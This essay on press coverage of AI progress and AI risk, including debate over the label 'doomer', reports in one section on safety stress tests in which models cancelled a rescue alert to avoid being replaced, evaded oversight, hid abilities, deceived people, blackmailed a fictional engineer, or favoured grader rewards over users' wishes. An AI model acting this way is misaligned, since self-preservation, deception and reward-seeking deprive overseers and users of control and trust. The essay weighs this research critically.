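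The argument resumed in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5. New Scientist reported that the model's modest gains suggested progress was slowing, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was hitting a wall. Newport asked in the New Yorker whether today's AI might be about as good as it will get for a while. On his own site, in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he quoted Marcus calling GPT-5 "overdue, overhyped, and underwhelming."

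Lovely responded in Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. He mainly objected that people had compared GPT-4 with much older technology but GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. He asked the New Scientist reporter which tests showed a smaller leap. One was a general knowledge test on which GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, so GPT-5 could gain at most 14 points. On a harder coding test with more room to improve, a late-2023 version of GPT-4 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

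He also used figures from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimates how long a programming task would take a human if a model can complete it half the time:

| Model | Length of task |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

Lovely conceded that the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was proportionally a little smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that this suggested a relative slowdown. But the later jump took 29 months and the earlier one 34, so the length of task that models could complete on METR's benchmark doubled slightly faster in the later period, about every 6.1 months rather than every 6.7. Progress did not slow by this measure, so he may have conceded too much. However, Luu has said that the benchmark isn't meaningful, and Lovely himself cites a METR experiment suggesting that AI tools can make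 programmers less productive while giving them the impression that the tools help.

His best evidence of poor journalism is a single quotation. The Financial Times quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, as saying that it made sense for people to focus on applications rather than on abstract ideas like AGI. It left out his next sentence, in which he warned that the technology was still advancing very rapidly. After Brundage complained, the paper changed the article without mentioning the change in a correction.

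Lovely is less convincing on the damage such stories did. He notes that President Trump's decision to allow sales of certain Nvidia chips to China came soon after David Sacks declared the doomers' predictions wrong, but the timing doesn't show that coverage of GPT-5 influenced the decision. He also puts much of the blame for the story on OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had oversold the model, and the launch went badly.

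Lovely has turned out to be right on the main question of whether progress was stalling. The New Yorker has since reported the change too. In November 2026 it published a long article by Rivka Galchen on AI solving mathematical problems that had gone unsolved for decades, according to the summary on Longreads.

### Capable is not the same as dangerous

If every newspaper had reported these results accurately, readers would know that AI is powerful, but not whether it is likely to cause a catastrophe. A system's ability to prove the Unique Games Conjecture would not show whether it deceives the people who use it.

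Sometimes one test bears on both questions. Testers found that Mythos was skilled at exploiting software flaws, which is a danger in itself because criminals could use that skill. Lovely wrote in TIME in August 2026 that the risks of AI models "scale with their capabilities". This is plausible in the sense that a more capable system can do more damage when something goes wrong, but estimating how often something will go wrong requires separate evidence.

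Lovely's Bloomberg essay, which he excerpted in Obsolete, opens with an example of such evidence. Researchers working with Anthropic gave leading models a scenario in which an executive who planned to replace them lay unconscious in a server room with too little oxygen. Each model could cancel the rescue alert but had been told to cancel only false alarms. Just over half cancelled it, and some wrote that this would protect them from replacement. In earlier tests by Apollo Research, which Lovely described in Time, models told to pursue a goal at all costs sometimes tried to evade oversight or hide their abilities. In rare cases, models deceived people without that instruction.

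These experiments show that models can behave this way, but not how often they do so in ordinary use, because researchers designed the situations to make bad behaviour tempting.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a July 2026 study by Højmark and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined a possible cause. The researchers took versions of o3 from successive stages of a training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader would reward one thing and that its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader would reward. A model that mainly pursues good marks will serve its users only as long as what they want also earns good marks. But pursuing good marks is very different from seeking power, and companies do give the models they sell safety training.

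The press has covered this kind of research. The news agency AFP ran a story by Urbain in June 2025, *AI is learning to lie, scheme, and threaten its creators*, which Fortune also ran. Common Dreams, a progressive site of the kind that Kagan-Kans might have expected to dismiss it, reported on a 2026 British study of chatbots "scheming" against their users. Coverage can also make the evidence sound worse than it is. Fortune's headline made clear that the behaviour occurred in stress tests, but its photo caption described Claude blackmailing an engineer over an affair as though this had really happened, when Anthropic's testers had made up both the engineer and the affair.

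### The comparison with climate change

Hashim has compared coverage of AI with early coverage of climate change, and Transformer's essay on the left contains a similar comparison. Carbon dioxide makes up only 0.04% of the atmosphere, which sounds negligible, but its molecules absorb infrared radiation, unlike those of nitrogen and oxygen. Kagan-Kans thinks "it only predicts the next word" misleads people in the same way. In both cases, the speaker treats a true description of a mechanism as proof that its effects must be small.

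The comparison with climate coverage works well for claims about capability. Testers can measure whether a model repairs software, just as scientists can measure warming, and a journalist who dismisses either set of measurements makes the same mistake.

The climate comparison works much less well for AI catastrophe, because experts don't broadly agree about it. Critics of climate coverage usually say that reporters hid a broad scientific agreement by giving a few contrarians equal time. With AI, Hinton and Bengio take the danger of catastrophe very seriously, while Marcus rejects the forecast of human extinction and Bender doubts that the systems are as powerful as companies claim. A reporter who presents the experts as divided is describing them correctly. Hashim's choice of *early* climate coverage helps his case somewhat, because scientists agreed less then. But it also assumes that the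 experts will eventually adopt the worried view, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

### What counting articles can show

Two content analyses from 2025 measured which risks the news covers. The same three researchers conducted both, using English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, January 2025) examined 16,312 articles from 27 countries that mentioned at least one negative effect of AI. The language model GPT-4o summarised the effects and sorted them into categories. Risks to society, such as job losses and political manipulation, appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Existential risk, a category that included loss of control over AI, appeared in 7.24%. Right-leaning outlets mentioned it more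 often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%).

The 7% figure is approximate. The researchers compared GPT-4o's sorting with their own on about a thousand examples, and it scored 0.60 on a scale where 1 is perfect, although they kept only the categories where it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. They also could not retrieve most of the articles they had identified, often because of paywalls, so subscription newspapers are probably under-represented.

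In the second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham and colleagues analysed 12,385 articles from six countries. GPT-4o did much better this time, scoring 0.90. But the study has no separate figure for extinction, which it includes in a wider category of safety failures and limitations. That category appeared in 20% of the American articles. Within it, left-leaning outlets tended to write about weak guardrails and right-leaning ones about mass harm or extinction. The researchers also concluded that news organisations focus more than academics do on tangible effects on society. This finding gives some support to the complaint that technical evidence gets too little attention, but it may only mean that editors know what their readers care about.

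Neither study can show whether journalists explained the evidence well. An article that mocks the idea of extinction and one that carefully describes an experiment on deception would both count as mentions. The sample also ends in October 2024, before GPT-5, Mythos and Apollo's tests of deception.

### The opposite complaint

Other critics think the press is too close to the AI industry. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a scholar of journalism, and two colleagues titled their 2018 study of British coverage *An Industry-Led Debate*. Others, including Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about media coverage of technology, complain that the press overplays the risk of extinction.

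Nielsen's criticism is compatible with Lovely's. Reporters who base their coverage on product launches will sound excited when a company announces something impressive and disappointed when it oversells, which is much of what happened with GPT-5. Neither reaction shows readers how fast the technology is improving. Weiss-Blatt's complaint is harder to reconcile with the January figures, since articles on risks to society outnumbered those on existential risk by about seven to one. But a brief mention counts as much as a front-page story in those figures, so extinction could still be more prominent than they suggest.

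AI ethics critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments published in PNAS in 2025. People started out much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction. Reading headlines about existential risk made them more worried about that risk, but no less worried about immediate harms. These results match the research that Lovely described in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity*, an interview with the writer Patrick McKenzie.

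This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection. Lovely acknowledged a stronger version, that politicians have limited time, so a Congress busy with extinction risk may neglect bias. Experiments on readers cannot rule that out. He added that headlines about AI and bias have become more common since ChatGPT came out, but those about existential risk have increased even more. Critics who work on bias are therefore getting more coverage than before, but less relative to existential risk.

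## Is "doomer" an unfair word for people worried about AI?

The complaint about the word "doomer" is part of a broader complaint that journalists describe the people who fear AI without discussing what they fear. When Hashim said that journalists treat these ideas as oddities, Filan compared this to coverage of Christian Dispensationalists, who expect the second coming of Christ. Magazines profile them, but no columnist asks whether Kamala Harris or Donald Trump would bring the second coming sooner. Hashim replied that journalists would have to absorb the idea before they could write that kind of column about AI.

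There were exceptions even then. Filan bet that The New York Times had not recently run a column on which candidate would be better at avoiding an AGI catastrophe, but one like it appeared a few days after the recording.

Piper's 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is an example of engaging with the belief. In the book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humans at everything, would kill everyone on Earth. Piper writes in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* that all that matters with a claim like this one is whether it is correct, though she admits that reviewers are tempted to reflect on the author or the cultural moment.

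Yudkowsky and Soares defend three premises: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. Piper accepts that a superintelligence could destroy us, and says human plans to contain it are like a cookie raid by five-year-olds. After reading the book, she still did not know whether people could shape an AI's wants well enough to survive.

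Piper also says the book relies on two premises that it barely defends. The first is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. She thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with the book is about this premise. The second is that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. She calls the book the most frustrating she has read in several years, but still concludes that nobody should be building superintelligence.

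Piper's review shows readers which steps of the book's argument to doubt, which a profile of Yudkowsky would not do. The review in Lawfare, a site about law and national security, also called the book's thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to give an AI the goals its makers intend.

Other critics want journalists to report more about the people who hold these worries. Émile Torres belonged to the movement concerned with existential risk for ten years and now attacks it. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) complains that journalists keep giving its members a platform while knowing little about their worldview or its role in starting the race to build superintelligence. Torres names Piper and Hashim among the few who do know. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* makes a similar complaint. This history is worth reporting because it helps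 explain why the heads of AI companies talk about extinction, though it doesn't show whether they are right to do so.

### How worried is a doomer?

The online explainer *What is an "AI doomer"?* gives three meanings of the term. The first is someone who thinks extinction is plausible enough to justify sacrifices to prevent it, a view held by many AI researchers and some heads of AI labs. The second is someone who thinks extinction is highly probable but still worth fighting. The third is someone who has given up, a sense common in arguments about climate change but rare in arguments about AI.

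Yudkowsky has put the odds of extinction at 99.5%, and Soares told Samuel that his own figure was "above 95 percent". Soares also objected to the word "risk", saying that people in a car careening towards a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk".

Most people worried about AI are far from certain that it will cause a catastrophe. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that over half of the 1,580 AI researchers in a 2024 survey gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. He adds that most of them were academics with no company affiliation. Coxon's resignation popularized "p(doom)", slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. At the time, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gave the usual figures as 10%, 20% and "sometimes far higher".

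If 10% is enough to make someone a doomer, more than half of the researchers in that survey are doomers, and the word no longer describes a faction. A 90% threshold would exclude most of the people journalists call doomers.

The word also covers people who disagree about what to do. Piper compares the split to the one between centrist and progressive Democrats. The centrists want to study AI as it becomes more powerful, and say they will support regulation if the worst fears prove right. Yudkowsky's faction wants a worldwide ban now. Piper explains their reasoning by comparing AI to an aeroplane with a 50-50 chance of crashing, which you would ground before running tests. Someone whose estimate is much lower than 99.5% could accept this argument and favour a ban, while someone whose estimate is very high could settle for monitoring because a ban seems politically hopeless. So even if readers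 knew a person's exact p(doom), they would not know what that person wants governments to do.

The meaning became looser still in 2026. In September, the programmer Fernando Borretti called himself a doomer. Much of his worry in *The Education of a Doomer* (Borretti, 2026) is political. If AI makes people economically useless, he argues, they can no longer resist a government by withdrawing their labour, and the government has little reason to support them. Someone could share these worries and still think extinction very unlikely.

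The same month, Jacobin ran its review of Lovely's book under the headline "Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?" In the standfirst, Jacobin accepts that AI poses major threats to jobs and security, and says that managing them will mean taking on the industry's concentrated power. So "doomerism" in this headline seems to mean hopelessness rather than a belief that AI is dangerous. Yet days earlier Jacobin had published Seymour's essay, in which he treated "doomsaying" as a sales pitch.

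AI ethics critics often use the word for people inside the industry. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) call doomers and boosters "two sides of the same coin" because, they say, both think powerful AI is inevitable and will be good for us if we handle it well. This describes some company executives, but it is only half right about Yudkowsky. He told Samuel that superintelligence was our species' only hope of eventually colonising the galaxies, but he and Soares are asking governments to ban it, so they cannot think it is inevitable in the near term.

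After the November midterms, a Politico headline used "AI doomers" for the safety hawks, populists and child-safety advocates who had united against the AI companies. The journalism critic Jeff Jarvis (2026) protested in *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* that the real doomers are the people building AI, who say it could doom humankind and want control of it anyway.

### The case against the word

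"Doomer" is often an insult. David Sacks has blamed "the Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' dislike of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the software company Palantir, dismissed "AI doomerism" as a Silicon Valley fantasy, the conservative site Townhall reported (Bolt, 2026). In Silicon Valley, "doomer" has become the lowest-status label a person can have, shorthand for a pessimist with little initiative, according to a podcast interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi. If so, an engineer who privately puts the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10% has a reason not to say so.

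A more specific harm is that "doomer" covers everyone worried about AI, so Sacks could present a setback for the boldest forecasters as a defeat for them all. After the disappointing launch of GPT-5, he wrote, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." GPT-5 did count against forecasts that AGI was about to arrive. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence", and Helen Toner said that AGI at any time in the next 30 years would be reason enough to have many people working on the problem. Critics of Sacks used harsh language too. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the "AI 2027" forecast, described the tweets by Sacks and a White House colleague as "deranged and/or dishonest".

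Some AI safety advocates also argue that the label turns an opinion into an identity. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of catastrophe can lower that estimate when new evidence comes in. If their friends and opponents all know them as a doomer, changing their mind means leaving a camp. This is a fair point, but it applies to almost any group name, including "AI safety advocate", and people on social media would probably form camps whatever the label.

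### The case for it

"Doomer" is short and widely understood, while "people who assign a substantial probability to an AI catastrophe" is too long for a headline. Some people the word describes, such as Borretti, use it without embarrassment, and others who work on AI safety use it among themselves without hostility.

Reporters need some term for these people, and the alternatives to "doomer" have faults too. "AI safety" covers plenty of work that has nothing to do with extinction, and the psychologist Steven Pinker distinguishes it from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). "AI pessimist" would include Bender, who is about as pessimistic about AI as anyone but dismisses fears of a machine god. Yudkowsky has promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", which has not caught on because it is awkward to say.

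### What the four journalists do

The objection to "doomer" comes mainly from AI safety advocates. None of the four journalists has campaigned against the word, and two use it freely.

Lovely begins his article for MIT Technology Review with "It's a weird time to be an AI doomer." The opening part, which he reproduced in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. He notes that many of them would rather call themselves AI safety advocates than literal doomsayers, but he continues to call them doomers. Most told him they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. The article introduces Geoffrey Hinton as the Nobel laureate "who's not sure what's coming", which is probably accurate but is an odd way to describe a doomer. Lovely was more even-handed in his earlier Jacobin feature, *Can Humanity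 Survive AI*, where he wrote that people sometimes call the group "AI safety advocates or doomers".

Samuel's Vox essay about Yudkowsky and Soares's book has a harsher headline: *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*. She compares two stories about AI to the drawing that can be seen as either a rabbit or a duck. In one story, AI is a normal technology, like electricity, and society will adapt to it with the help of safety research and sensible rules. In the other, superintelligence kills us all. Samuel trained in philosophy and can usually weigh rival arguments, but she found it hard to keep both stories in view at once and concluded that they were two worldviews.

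She defines a worldview as a combination of basic assumptions, evidence and ways of interpreting it, methods of prediction, and values. These parts fit together so well that someone looking at the whole may not notice a faulty one. She therefore proposes to take both stories apart, and then asks whether we need a different one altogether.

Samuel tells readers to look for hidden assumptions, and Piper did much the same in picking out two premises that, in Piper's view, the book had barely defended. But the headline of Samuel's essay misrepresents it. Samuel calls many of the book's arguments "alarmingly compelling" and thinks that both sides have a worldview, while the headline presents having one as a failing of the doomers alone.

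Samuel and Lovely may not have chosen their headlines, since editors usually write them. But both use "doomer" in their own prose, and Lovely put it in the title of his newsletter post. Piper's review refers instead to "centrists" and to Yudkowsky's faction. Hashim's publication, Transformer, uses "AI safety community", though its piece *The AI safety movement needs normies* calls people outside the movement "normies".

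A headline containing "doomer" is also a poor guide to the article's attitude. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025), in The Atlantic, sounds mocking, but according to the standfirst these voices are becoming "harder to dismiss". Michigan Public's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* (2025) includes a photo caption noting that Anthropic's chief executive signed a 2023 statement acknowledging a risk of extinction. Readers who saw only the headline would not expect to find him among the doomers.

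Writers worried about AI also use an unfair label for people who dismiss the risk. The Nation headed Futrelle's essay with the phrase "AI Risk Deniers", borrowing "deniers" from arguments about climate change. Experts are still divided about AI catastrophe, so calling people deniers assumes what Futrelle had to prove.

"Doomer" is unfair when it replaces a description of someone's views, but much less so when the writer also says what those views are. Samuel calls Yudkowsky "a highly influential AI doomer" and gives his 99.5% estimate in the same sentence, so readers are unlikely to confuse him with a researcher who puts the odds at 10%.
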